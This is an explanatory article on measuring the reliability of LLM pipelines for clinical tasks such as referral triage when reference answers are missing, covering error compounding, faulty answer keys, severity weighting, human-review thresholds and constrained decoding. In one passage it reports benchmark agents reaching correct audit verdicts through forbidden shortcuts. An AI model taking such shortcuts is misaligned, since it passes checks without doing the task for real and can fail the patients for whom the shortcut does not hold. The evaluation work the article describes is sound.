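# Evaluating the reliability of LLM-based pipelines when reference answers are incomplete or unavailable

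## What is being evaluated, and why are the right answers missing?

An LLM-based pipeline is a series of processing steps, at least one of which uses a large language model (LLM), that turns an input into an output someone acts on. Developers have built such pipelines to turn clinical notes into database records, sort referral letters and screen studies for medical reviews. The usual way to measure a pipeline's reliability is to run it on inputs that have reference answers and count the matches. A reference answer, also called ground truth, is the output people accept as right for a given input. Very often, reference answers are incomplete or don't exist. According to *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026), a paper on reducing false statements in industrial LLM output, ground truth is typically unavailable for each new case once a system is in use. A test-set score then gives an expected error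 rate but doesn't guarantee that the output for a particular case is right.

### One letter, step by step

Take hospital referrals. A general practitioner writes to a rheumatology clinic about a patient, and someone at the clinic has to decide how soon to see that patient. Roberts (2026), in *Automating the triage of rheumatology outpatient referrals*, tested 23 language models on this decision, using five categories that run from Emergency (within one day) to Routine (within twelve months). A pipeline built around the decision might work like this:

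1. The letter arrives. If it is a scan, optical character recognition (OCR) software turns the image into text.
2. A retrieval step looks up what the model will need, such as the clinic's triage rules, earlier letters about the patient and candidate codes from a medical terminology.
3. Software puts all of this into a prompt and calls the model, which writes a triage record with the suspected diagnosis, key findings, current drugs and an urgency category.
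4. A parser converts the model's text into named fields that other software can use, or reports that it cannot.
5. Automatic checks test the record. Is the urgency one of the five categories? Does the finding it quotes occur in the letter?
6. A nurse or specialist reviews some or all of the records and may change them.
7. If a step fails, a fallback takes over: the software calls the model again, applies a fixed rule, or hands the letter to a person.

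The example combines features of real systems. The system in *Schema-Grounded LLM Extraction for FHIR Patient Digital Twins* (2026) converts clinical notes into a standard format for health data. When a record fails validation, the software sends the error messages back to the model for up to three repairs. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026), a dataset of fields drawn from hospital discharge summaries, reverses the usual order for some sections by applying fixed rules first and using the LLM only when their result fails a check. A hospital pipeline in *Design and implementation of an end-to-end AI-driven colonoscopy recall workflow at scale* extracted the recommended interval until a patient's next colonoscopy from old reports and showed clinicians each interval beside the passage that supported it.

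### The model and the pipeline

Roberts's experiment evaluated models on their own. Each model received clean letters written for the experiment and assigned each letter a category, with no scans to misread and no reviewer to correct mistakes. The best models matched the specialists' consensus on 18 of 20 letters, but a pipeline built on one of them could do better or much worse.

*The Decomposition Tax* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measures how much accuracy a model can lose when a task is split into stages. A small open model, gemma-3-12B, solved 79.5% of 200 problems from a mathematics benchmark in a single call, but only 15.0% when the work was split into four stages that each saw only the previous stage's output. Showing every stage the original problem raised the figure to 55.5%, so withholding it accounted for about 40 points of the loss. Most of the loss came from stages that condense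 their input. For example, a stage told to list the numerical quantities in a problem drops the relationships between them, and later stages can't recover them. In a three-stage version, an instruction to keep those relationships cut the loss from 36.5 points to 7.0. The four-stage loss was the largest in 118 tests, all on mathematics and with models of modest size, so most pipelines will probably lose less. But a triage pipeline that summarises the letter and then triages the summary could lose information in the same way.

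The prompts and software around a model can also make a pipeline more accurate. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) compared a commercial system with its underlying model alone on 400 spreadsheet tasks. The full system got 91.25% right, and the model alone got 80.25%. Better prompts and supporting software account for 9.5 of those 11 points, and a step that recalculates and checks the finished spreadsheet accounts for the other 1.5. The vendor evaluated its own product and took the baseline from a public leaderboard instead of rerunning the model under the same conditions, so I would trust the direction of the difference more than its size. Either way, evaluating the model alone doesn't measure how well the pipeline performs.

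### How errors compound

If a pipeline has *n* stages, each right with probability *p*, and errors are independent, the chance that every stage is right is *p*ⁿ. For ten stages that are each right 95% of the time, that is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

Lin and Yeh (2026), in *meta-pipe*, do this calculation for their own ten-stage pipeline, which automates systematic reviews (studies that collect and pool the existing research on a medical question). They think the result substantially overstates the problem, for three reasons. First, people correct errors at fixed decision points. Second, many errors do not compound. For example, a study wrongly discarded at screening is missing from later steps but does not corrupt them. Third, the statistical stages run ordinary code, which introduces no LLM errors.

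The point about ordinary code is the easiest to accept. If three of the ten stages made no errors, the product would rise to 0.95⁷, about 70%. The point about absent studies is weaker, because a review that lacks an important trial can reach the wrong conclusion even with no other mistakes. Lin and Yeh themselves call it an empirical question whether oversight at the human decision points improves or degrades the pipeline's accuracy, and they have no validation data yet.

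Much also depends on what the 95% measures. If it is each stage's success rate in the running pipeline, counted over all letters, then between 50% and 95% of letters come through without errors. The figure is 50% if the ten stages all fail on different letters, and 95% if they all fail on the same difficult ones. Assuming independence gives 60%, near the bottom of that range. If each stage was instead measured alone on carefully prepared inputs, the 60% figure can be too optimistic, because the summaries and codes that earlier stages deliver may be poorer than the ones in the test.

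Checks change the sum again, and Dastidar writes down how. Let *c* be the share of errors that a check catches, *r* the share of caught errors that the system then repairs, *f* the share of correct steps that the check wrongly flags, and *b* the share of those false alarms that end in damage. The success rate per step becomes

*p*′ = *p*(1 − *fb*) + (1 − *p*)*cr*

The check helps only if (1 − *p*)*cr* is larger than *pfb*. On the spreadsheet tasks, Dastidar measured a catch rate *c* of about 0.20 and a repair rate *r* of about 0.75, and saw no damage from false alarms. Those rates are for whole tasks, but if we apply them to each step as an illustration, the accuracy of a step rises from 95% to 95.75%, and the chance of getting ten steps right rises from 60% to about 65%. A check that also ruined 0.8% of the correct steps would cancel the gain.

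Real systems do not seem to correct themselves much by default. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had an LLM annotate the logs of 95 failed runs in which several model-driven agents worked on a task together. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. The sample includes only failures, so it leaves out errors that a system did repair. Scores do not always fall much on longer tasks. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, ran ten open models on 396 tasks, which take a person from five minutes to over two hours. Over that range, the average partial-credit score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 on software tasks, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 on document processing, which is closer to triage. The time a task takes a person is not the same as its number of stages, but the contrast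 is a reason to measure a pipeline from end to end, using reference answers, instead of multiplying the success rates of its stages.

### How reference answers go missing

Some reference answers are missing because they take too much work to produce. Lin and Yeh estimate that a traditional systematic review takes about 1,100 person-hours, so producing a hundred new ones to test a pipeline would take about 110,000. A reference answer for a single referral takes far less work, but it has to include whatever the pipeline left out. Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* that the only way to find omissions so far is to compare the output with the source by hand. Their example is bleomycin, a chemotherapy drug that can leave the lungs sensitive to high oxygen levels for years. A risk summary that omits past bleomycin treatment looks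 complete to anyone who has not read the whole record, and the patient may then receive a dangerous amount of oxygen under anaesthetic.

Sometimes answers exist for only part of the data. *Systematic literature review and narrative synthesis of the use of natural language* (Fung, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) describes an Australian study of ear, nose and throat referrals in which 9.6% of the 17,378 letters had labels. If people label only the cases they had some reason to review, those cases may differ from the rest.

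Other answers arrive late. Roberts cites an earlier rheumatology series in which the urgency grade changed in almost half of cases after the specialist saw the patient. In those cases, the specialist needed the examination as well as the letter to settle the grade. The triage decision also determines how long the patient waits, so if the pipeline wrongly marks a patient as Routine, it may take up to a year for anyone to find out.

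A letter can also have more than one acceptable answer. For 8 of Roberts's 20 letters, the specialists concluded that either of two adjacent categories was correct, and a model scored a point for choosing either. An answer key with only one category per letter would have marked some acceptable answers as errors.

Expert disagreement is a separate problem, in which each specialist may be sure of a different answer. The four rheumatologists chose the same category for only half of the letters before they agreed on a consensus. Any two of them chose the same category 68.3% of the time and came within one category of each other 98.3% of the time. In *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, Yang and Ko reviewed 71 studies and found that evaluation panels generally had five members or fewer and that evaluators' subjectivity was among the main limitations.

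Finally, an answer key may be complete but wrong. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, audited the standard benchmark for sorting scanned documents and found wrong labels on about 10.5% of its 400,000 pages, ranging from 1.5% of the résumés to 31.3% of the letters. Yet the best reported accuracy is 98.8%. A model with that score disagrees with the labels on only 1.2% of the test pages. If the test pages have the same share of wrong labels, the model must have learned to reproduce most of the mistakes, and it can be right on at most about 91% of the pages.

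In medicine, the bias has gone the other way. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, audited MedCalc-Bench, a test of medical score calculations, and judged at least 27% of its test labels to be likely wrong or impossible to compute. Scoring leading models against the original labels understated their accuracy by 16 to 23 percentage points. A faulty answer key can therefore overstate or understate a system's accuracy, and the score alone does not show which has happened. It is useful to sort apparent mistakes into three groups, as the audit *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) does: the model was wrong, the grader failed to recognise a right answer, or the question or its reference solution was defective.

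### What evaluators can measure instead

Without a complete answer key, evaluators combine several layers of partial evidence. Format compliance means that the output parses and meets its declared schema: required fields, types and allowed values. Output validity means that the content passes checks that follow from the task or the source and need no reference answer, such as ranges, consistency between fields and traceability to the text. A triage record that gives the urgency as "soon" fails on format. A record that lists a swollen knee that isn't in the letter can pass on format but fail on validity. A record can pass both and still be wrong if it quotes the letter faithfully but marks the case "Routine", overlooking signs of an artery inflammation that threatens the patient's sight.

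A pipeline's outputs can parse and still be wrong. All 2,760 model calls in Roberts's experiment returned an interpretable category, but some of those categories were wrong in the dangerous direction. Rahman (2026), in *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation*, ran 60 consumer-complaint cases through a three-stage pipeline, once with intact evidence and three times with evidence damaged in different ways. In all nine comparisons, the damage lowered the stage success rate while the share of outputs that parsed rose, though three of the nine rises could be chance. The experiment used one model and one run, and success depended on a judgment field in the output, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other systems.

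An override occurs when a person changes, rejects or replaces the pipeline's output, as when a nurse moves a patient from Semi-Urgent to Urgent. A fallback is what the pipeline does instead of using the model's normal output. It may retry, return a default value, apply a fixed rule, call another model, give no answer or hand the case to a person. Coverage is the share of inputs that the pipeline handles without a fallback. If 1,000 letters come in and 100 go to a nurse because a check failed, coverage is 90%.

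Each layer answers its own question:

| Layer | Question |
|---|---|
| Format compliance | Can other software use this output? |
| Output validity | Is the content consistent with the task and the source? |
| Stability | Does the same letter, repeated or reworded, lead to the same record? |
| Judgments by other models | Does a second model accept the output, and how often is that verdict right? |
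| Human-labelled sample | When people check a small set of outputs, how many are wrong? |
| Human overrides | How often do the people who receive the output change it? |
| Fallback behaviour | Does the pipeline step aside when it should, and does the substitute work? |

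## Why can a single accuracy score mislead when errors are dangerous?

Suppose a hospital had a reference answer for every referral letter and could calculate the pipeline's accuracy. A missed emergency would count the same as a routine patient seen a week too early. The score also would not reflect which patients the mistakes affected or whether anyone could have identified the wrong records in time. Two pipelines with equal accuracy can therefore do very different amounts of harm.

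### Weighing errors by severity

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had 50 doctors compare LLM-written clinical notes with transcripts of the consultations. The team used its annotation platform, CREOLA, to run 18 experiments of 25 notes each, mostly varying the prompts and the order of the steps. Two doctors checked each note, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. The team counted a sentence in the note as a hallucination if the transcript didn't support it, and a clinically relevant sentence in the transcript as an omission if the note left out its content. The doctors called an error major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

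| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 (notes) | 49,590 (transcripts) |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 | 286 |
| Major errors as a share of errors | 44% | 16.7% |
| Major errors as a share of sentences | 0.65% | 0.58% |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

The overall error rate is more than twice as high for omissions as for hallucinations. If we count only major errors, hallucinations have the higher rate, 0.65% compared with 0.58%. But these rates aren't directly comparable, because hallucinations are measured as a share of the sentences in the notes and omissions as a share of the sentences in the transcripts, which are almost four times as numerous and include small talk that no note should contain. Per note, major omissions are more than three times as common as major hallucinations.

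Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to lead to harm. This is true per error, since 44% of hallucinations were major, compared with 17% of omissions. But on these counts, hallucinations probably don't do more harm in total.

Most people would give minor errors some weight instead of ignoring them. If a major error counts *w* times as much as a minor one, the weighted rates are

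hallucinations: (107 + 84*w*) / 12,999  omissions: (1,426 + 286*w*) / 49,590

The two are equal when *w* is about 30. If a major error counts as ten times as bad as a minor one, omissions are still the bigger problem, even per sentence. Per note, omissions are worse at any weight because both major and minor omissions are more common.

The weights given to different errors matter most when a team has to choose between versions of a pipeline. One of the two best prompts in the study produced 1 major hallucination and 10 major omissions in 25 notes, while the other produced 2 major hallucinations and no major omissions. The second is better unless a major hallucination is more than ten times as bad as a major omission.

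The overall rates of 1.47% and 3.45% are averages over good and bad versions. In one experiment, the model had to extract a list of facts before writing the note. No one would deploy that version, yet it produced 25 of the 84 major hallucinations. The model was a 2023 release of GPT-4, the patients were actors, and the authors all worked for Tortus AI, which was developing its own note-writing product. The rates are a poor guide to current systems, but the problem with the denominators would arise for any model.

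Severity grades also depend on who does the grading. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) checked 565 notes from three commercial note-taking products. They used AI models to propose errors, then other model calls to try to refute them. They found at least one confirmed error in 31.3% of the notes and graded 476 of 617 errors as critical. A physician on the team regraded 20 of the errors, matching 16 of the original grades and raising 4. A second, independent clinician tended to give lower grades than the original ones.

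The standard for what counts as an error mattered even more. Fox and colleagues had the same model review the candidate errors from a fifth of the notes twice, using the same evidence but first a strict instruction and then a lenient one. The model upheld 9.3% of the candidates under the strict instruction and 79.0% under the lenient one. Severity-weighted scores for two pipelines are therefore comparable only if both were scored under the same written rules for what counts as an error and how bad it is.

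### Rare cases can fail while the average stays high

In an invented example, Pipeline A sorts 1,000 triage records, 950 for routine patients and 50 for urgent ones. It gets 920 of the routine records and 30 of the urgent ones right, for an overall accuracy of 95%. But its accuracy is 96.8% on routine patients and only 60% on urgent ones, so it sends 20 of the 50 urgent patients to the wrong queue.

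| | Routine right (of 950) | Urgent right (of 50) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline A | 920 | 30 | 95.0% |
| Pipeline B | 900 | 48 | 94.8% |
| Mark every patient routine | 950 | 0 | 95.0% |
| Mark every patient urgent | 0 | 50 | 5.0% |

Pipeline A is no more accurate than a rule that marks every patient as routine without reading the letters. Pipeline B is slightly less accurate than A but misses 2 urgent patients instead of 20. If missing an urgent patient is *w* times as bad as rushing a routine one, A's weighted error total is 30 + 20*w* and B's is 50 + 2*w*. B's total is lower when *w* is above about 1.11, so A is the better choice only if missing an urgent patient is barely worse than rushing a routine one.

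Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) found something similar in a real product. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, they gave OpenAI's consumer health service written descriptions of patients and asked how soon each should get care. Of its 480 responses to cases with a single right answer, 66% were correct. Accuracy was 93% for patients who should see a doctor within weeks and 77% for those who should see one within 24 to 48 hours, but only 48% for emergencies and 35% for patients who could stay at home. In all 33 emergency errors, the service recommended care within 24 to 48 hours instead of the emergency department.

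The team wrote each case in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as vital signs and blood results. The added findings raised overall accuracy from 54.6% to 77.9%, but the service rated emergencies as less urgent in 18 of 32 responses (56.2%), up from 15 (46.9%). That increase could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that the findings made the service worse at handling emergencies. Still, average accuracy can rise by 23 points with no visible improvement on the cases where an error is most dangerous.

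A score for one subgroup is also an average and can mislead in the same way. The emergencies in the main test were four descriptions of two conditions. The service under-triaged a severe asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses, but diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, in only 5 of 32. In an extra test on four textbook emergencies, such as stroke and anaphylaxis, it made no under-triage errors in 128 responses. Pooling all six conditions would lower the rate of missed emergencies from 52% to 17%. Neither figure estimates how often the service would miss emergencies among its actual users, who bring a different mix of conditions.

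The test format may have mattered too. *ChatGPT Health performance* required a single answer from A to D. A reply, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), objects that this reduces graded advice to one token and that the prompt also banned clarifying questions. The objection affects how far the 52% applies to ordinary conversations, but it would apply less to a hospital pipeline that has to choose one category based on a letter.

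Some triage studies now use the rate of errors in the dangerous direction as their main result, because the direction of an error matters so much in triage. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) uses the share of emergencies that a chatbot placed in a less urgent category as its primary outcome, and treats overall accuracy as secondary. Good results on mild cases can't offset missed emergencies in this measure.

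### Can anyone tell which outputs are wrong?

Pipeline A makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 records. Suppose it also flags 100 records as doubtful, and a nurse corrects every mistake among them. If the flagged records include 45 of the 50 mistakes, 5 mistakes remain. If the pipeline places its flags at random, the nurse will find about 5 mistakes and about 45 will remain. In both cases, the accuracy before review is 95% and the nurse checks 100 records.

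*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents an evaluation method based on this difference. The method, READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment), evaluates AI agents, which are models that use tools over several steps to finish a task. It searches for the least human review needed for the agent and its reviewers to reach a target together, rather than measuring how often the agent is right by itself.

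They applied it to 16 agent systems and 750 clinical-audit cases from *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). In each case, the agent searches a hospital patient's record to answer a question, such as whether the patient's kidneys were injured within 48 hours of a CT scan. It answers "yes", "no", "data are missing" or "medically ambiguous", and states how confident it is. "Data are missing" counts as a right answer when the record does lack the necessary data.

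An oversight policy is a rule for deciding which outputs a person must check. Here the rule is a confidence threshold: the system accepts verdicts at or above it and sends the rest to a clinician. If *c* is the coverage, *a* is the share of accepted verdicts that are right, and *h* is the share of reviewed cases that the clinician gets right, the reliability of the whole arrangement is

*R* = *ca* + (1 − *c*)*h*

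The procedure then runs as follows:

1. Run the agent on every case and record its verdict, its confidence and whether the verdict was right.
2. On half of the cases (375), find the threshold that needs the least review while keeping *R* at least five points above the target. With a fixed cost per review, this is also the cheapest policy.
3. Freeze the threshold and apply it to the other 375 cases.
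4. Work out a 95% lower confidence bound for *R* on those cases. The policy qualifies only if the bound reaches the target.

Step 3 and the five-point margin in step 2 both matter because a threshold chosen for its results on one set of cases will usually do a little worse on new ones. Across all the systems and targets that Chatrath and colleagues tried, 95% of policies passed the final test with the margin and 46% passed without it. They call the result a deployment profile, which records the policy, whether it qualified, the reliability, the amount of review, the cost and the assumptions behind them.

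In the main comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of the first half of the cases and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 was right on 72.5%, so they would be tied on a leaderboard. But to qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%, or 147 and 111 of the 375 held-out cases.

The difference comes from their confidence ratings. If we randomly pick one right and one wrong verdict from the same model, the right one has the higher confidence about 68% of the time for Sonnet 5 and about 60% for GPT-5.4, counting ties as half, compared with 50% by chance. Across all 16 systems, accuracy was almost unrelated to how well confidence ranked right verdicts above wrong ones (correlation −0.12).

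The size of the gap depends heavily on *h*, though. No clinician reviewed the escalated cases in the study, so Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90% of them right. They then repeated the analysis with other values:

| Assumed share of reviewed cases that come out right | Review needed, GPT-5.4 | Review needed, Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68.8% | 41.6% |
| 85% | 49.9% | 29.6% |
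| 90% | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| 95% | 29.3% | 25.6% |
| 100% | 27.2% | 25.6% |

The two systems are nearly tied again if reviewers are perfect, but if reviewers are right 80% of the time, GPT-5.4 needs over 50% more review than Sonnet 5. A hospital would have to measure its own reviewers' accuracy before it could use the comparison.

The share of cases that need human review to meet a single reliability target can also mislead. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were both right on 66.4% of the first half, and Qwen's confidence was the better guide to its mistakes. Yet Qwen needed review on 61.9% of cases and MiniMax on 33.9%. Agents tend to output only a few distinct confidence levels, so a threshold can move only in jumps, and Qwen's nearest usable threshold raised its reliability to about 87%, far above the target. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five levels and could meet the target only if a person reviewed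 every case. Chatrath and colleagues therefore recommend comparing systems over a range of targets.

READY needs a reference answer for every case in both halves, so it doesn't solve the problem of missing ones. Clinicians directly decided only 11 of the 750 reference verdicts. An ensemble of three AI systems produced the other 739, and a board of clinicians checked a subset. Two of the three, based on GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were also among the 16 systems under test, so the answer key may contain some of their mistakes. The 76% target is also low for clinical work, and under the 90% assumption no policy could exceed 90%. Both papers come from Scale AI, which sells data and evaluation services to AI developers and has an interest in companies wanting this kind of test. The comparison between GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 is good evidence that equal accuracy can hide different review costs, but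 not that either system is ready for a hospital.

For some tasks, a model's stated confidence may not help reviewers find dangerous errors. In the study of psychiatric triage, the chatbots rated their confidence as high in 95.6% of 1,665 responses, including all 23 that under-triaged an emergency. Reviewing only the less confident answers would have caught none of those 23 errors.

An agent can also reach a correct verdict through a bad investigation. *CliniCARE-Bench* lists shortcuts that agents must not take in each kind of audit. When Chatrath and colleagues counted a verdict as correct only if the agent had avoided these shortcuts, accuracy fell by 4.8 to 14.8 points and the ranking of the systems changed. An agent that relies on a forbidden shortcut may fail on a patient for whom the shortcut doesn't work.

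### Accuracy out of what?

When a pipeline can hand cases over to people, its accuracy can be calculated with several different denominators. Suppose it answers 900 of 1,000 letters, 873 of them correctly, and leaves the other 100 to a nurse, who gets 90 right.

- On the letters it answered, the pipeline's accuracy is 873 out of 900, or 97%. The remaining 3% is its selective risk, the error rate among covered inputs only.
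- On all letters, counting those it didn't answer as failures, the figure is 87.3%.
- For the clinic as a whole, 963 of 1,000 letters end up in the right category. The residual error rate, which is the share of all inputs for which a wrong output leaves the whole system, people included, is 3.7%.

A nurse deciding whether to trust an answer on the screen needs the 97%. A manager working out how much labour the pipeline saves also needs the 90% coverage, and a patient cares about the 3.7%. A report that gives only the most flattering number can mislead, because a team can usually raise accuracy on answered cases by having the pipeline answer fewer of them. If the pipeline answered only its 500 easiest letters, its accuracy might rise to 99%, but the nurse would have to triage 500 letters instead of 100.

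The READY results show how much this can distort a comparison. Qwen-3.7-Plus was right on 66.4% of all cases in the first half, but on 79.8% of the half it was most confident about. Claude Opus 5 was right on 75.7% of all cases and 83.1% of its own most confident half. Comparing Qwen's 79.8% with Opus's 75.7% would make Qwen look like the better system, even though Opus scored higher on both measures.

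Missing answers can affect an accuracy score even when a system has no formal way to abstain. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three chatbots on questions from patients with breathing problems. Grok 4.1 matched the reference urgency in 95 of 150 responses, or 63.3%, but 6 responses contained no clear recommendation. Excluding those 6 would raise the figure to 66.0%. The study reports them on a separate line, so readers can calculate either figure.

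An error rate also depends on the unit being counted. The CREOLA study's hallucination rate of 1.47% is per sentence. Its notes averaged 29 sentences, so the same data give about 42 hallucinated sentences per 100 notes. Fox and colleagues' 31.3% is a share of notes, and it includes omissions. The two rates therefore can't be compared directly, and the roughly twentyfold gap between them doesn't show that the newer products were twenty times worse.

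### The case for one number

An average is still worth calculating, partly because it uses all of the data and so is less affected by chance. In the example of 1,000 records, the 95% margin of error is about ±1.4 points for pipeline A's overall accuracy, but about ±14 points for its accuracy on the 50 records of urgent patients. A team that compares systems on a dozen small subgroups will find some large differences that are only noise, and a vendor can choose whichever subgroup makes its system look best. An overall score that everyone agreed on beforehand is harder to manipulate.

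Averages often rank systems correctly, too. In the study of breathing problems, ChatGPT-5.5 matched the reference urgency most often, followed by Gemini 3.5 Flash and then Grok 4.1. Under-triage rates among the 50 high-risk responses give the same order, at 8%, 16% and 22%. The chatbot with the best overall score therefore also missed the fewest dangerous cases. But its under-triage rate over all 150 responses was only 4.7%, so anyone relying on that average would have underestimated the danger.

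A very high average accuracy also limits the error rate in any subgroup. If the overall error rate is *e* and a group makes up a share *q* of the cases, the group's error rate can't exceed *e*/*q*. With 95% accuracy and 5% urgent cases, that limit is 100%, so every urgent case could be wrong. With 99.9% accuracy, at most 2% of them can be. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper*, consider a similar argument about AI agents, that reliability might stop mattering as a separate problem once accuracy is high enough. They think agents working unsupervised in high-stakes settings would need between 99.9% and 99.999%. The formula suggests that the right figure depends on how rare the dangerous cases are. If only one patient in 1,000 has an emergency, a pipeline can be 99.9% accurate and miss every emergency.

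Teams also commonly use a single score to track a pipeline over time, and a sudden drop is a good reason to investigate. But the score can drop when the pipeline hasn't changed. If the share of urgent patients rose from 5% to 20%, pipeline A's accuracy would fall from 95% to 89.5% even if it performed just as well on each group. It is more dangerous when the score stays the same while the pipeline gets worse at identifying urgent patients. If A started getting 930 routine records right instead of 920, and 20 urgent ones instead of 30, its accuracy would stay at 95% while missed urgent patients rose from 20 to 30.

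Plain accuracy gives every error the same weight, but few people would choose equal weights for a missed emergency and a false alarm. The best argument for using a single score supports a weighted one instead. A hospital has to decide whether to switch the pipeline on, and a page of separate scores won't settle that. Whoever decides must trade some errors against others, and a weighted score at least puts that trade-off in writing, where other people can object to it.

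Rabanser and colleagues recommend reporting a reliability profile alongside accuracy. The profile covers how consistent an agent is across repeated runs, how well it handles changed conditions, whether it can predict its own failures and how much harm those failures do. They combine several of these into an overall reliability score, but leave out safety and report it separately because they are still refining how to measure it.

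### Averages and hard limits

Even a well-chosen weighted score lets enough small improvements offset a disaster, which many people would reject for the worst errors. If a missed emergency subtracts 100 points and a wrongly formatted date subtracts 1, a pipeline can miss one more emergency and keep the same score by formatting 100 more dates correctly. Raising the weight of a missed emergency to 1,000 still allows this, but it takes 1,000 dates instead of 100.

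A hard limit on dangerous errors prevents a pipeline from making up for them with good performance elsewhere. The hospital might require that a pipeline misplace at most 5% of urgent patients. Pipeline A misplaces 40% and fails, while Pipeline B misplaces 4% and passes, at least on these 50 records. Showing that a rare failure stays below a limit often takes a great many cases.

Limits don't work well alone either. The rule that marks every patient as urgent misses nobody and easily meets the limit, but it puts 950 routine patients in the urgent queue, where they would delay the other 50. The hospital can then use an average, either accuracy or weighted cost, to compare the options that meet the limit. B is the better option, with 94.8% accuracy against 5.0%. Applying the limits first and then the average keeps the benefits of a single score for most of the decision, without letting good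 results on routine letters offset missed emergencies.

READY has the same structure, since it minimises cost among the policies that reach a reliability target. But the target is an average over all cases, and the clinical-audit study counted every wrong verdict the same. For work where some failures are much worse than others, the method allows a second limit. This can cap either the probability of a particular severe event or the average loss among the worst cases (conditional value at risk). The published comparison of the 16 systems used neither cap, so its 39.2% and 29.6% are the amounts of review needed to control how often verdicts are wrong, not how much harm the wrong ones do.

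Adding such a limit would take more data. In a test set of 375 cases, the worst 1% is about four cases, and an average over four cases is weak evidence for a safety decision. Under Chatrath and colleagues' rule, the hospital should then record the evidence as insufficient and leave the limit unchanged.

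## What can be checked without knowing the right answer?

Software can reject many bad triage records without knowing how urgent the patient really is. It can put each record through a series of checks, starting with the simplest:

| Check | An error it can catch | An error that can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the output parse? | The model writes a polite introduction before the record | Any error in the content |
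| Does it meet the schema? | The urgency is "soon" | The urgency is the wrong one of the five categories |
| Are the required fields filled? | The list of current drugs is empty | The list has three of the patient's four drugs |
| Do the fields agree with each other? | An "Emergency" has an appointment in six weeks | The category and the appointment are both wrong |
| Can each value be traced to the source? | The letter doesn't mention a swollen knee | The letter mentions the knee, but it is the patient's mother's |
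| Does the record agree with an independent signal? | A "Routine" patient has blood tests that show severe inflammation | The blood tests miss the illness too |

The first two checks test format compliance, and the last three test output validity. The third can count as either, depending on whether the schema requires a field to contain something or only to exist.

### How software can guarantee the form

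Pipelines often ask a model for JSON, a text format that stores data in named fields. AI companies now offer settings that make the JSON follow a schema. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Structured Outputs*, the older "JSON mode" ensures only that the output is valid JSON, while the newer setting also makes it follow the schema. Google promises the same for Gemini models in *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* (2025), which lists data extraction as a use.

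A common way to enforce a schema is constrained decoding. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. As *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes, the software works out which tokens the schema allows at that point and sets the probability of all the others to zero. It then divides each allowed token's probability, *p*, by the total probability of the allowed tokens, *Z*, so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

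Suppose a model has reached the urgency field and gives "soon" a probability of 60%, "Routine" 30% and "Urgent" 10%, counting each as one token. The schema doesn't allow "soon", so *Z* is 0.4, and the other two rise to 75% and 25%. The record will pass the schema check with either value, but if the patient is urgent, it will probably be wrong. It also won't show that the model's most likely answer was the vague "soon".

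The guarantee therefore covers only the output's form. As *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) points out, it doesn't ensure that the output ever ends or that its meaning is right. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, a response may also not match the schema if the model refuses the request or the response is cut short.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that constrained decoding can't lower the chance of the right answer if the schema allows that answer and the prompt and preceding reasoning stay the same. If the right answer has probability *P* without the constraint, it has *P*/(*Z*₁*Z*₂…*Z*ₜ) with it, where each *Z* is the total probability of the allowed tokens at one step. No *Z* can exceed 1, so the result is never below *P*. The guarantee doesn't hold when a letter is too vague to triage but the schema offers only the five urgency categories, because the model then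 has to output one of them.

Constrained decoding can raise the probability of wrong answers more than that of the right one. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives an example in which it produces the string 00000 with probability 1/2 instead of 1/17. Those numbers arise, for instance, if a model gives equal probability to all 32 five-digit strings of 0s and 1s, and the rules allow only 00000 and the 16 strings that start with 1. The model starts with 0 half the time, and the constraint then forces four more 0s. Each string that starts with 1 keeps its original probability of 1/32 instead of rising to 1/17.

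Experiments on whether constrained decoding reduces accuracy have had mixed results. Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven open models and found that constrained decoding did at least as well as unconstrained decoding when the prompt and output format were the same. They attribute most of the accuracy losses in earlier studies to differences in prompts and formats. *LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026) tested 22 open models and GPT-4o on extracting data from 995 emails, with the schema already in the prompt. Enforcing the schema as well cut failed outputs from 1,597 to 18 and missing fields or values from 2,879 to 1,169, but wrong values and extra fields rose from 14,171 to 20,652.

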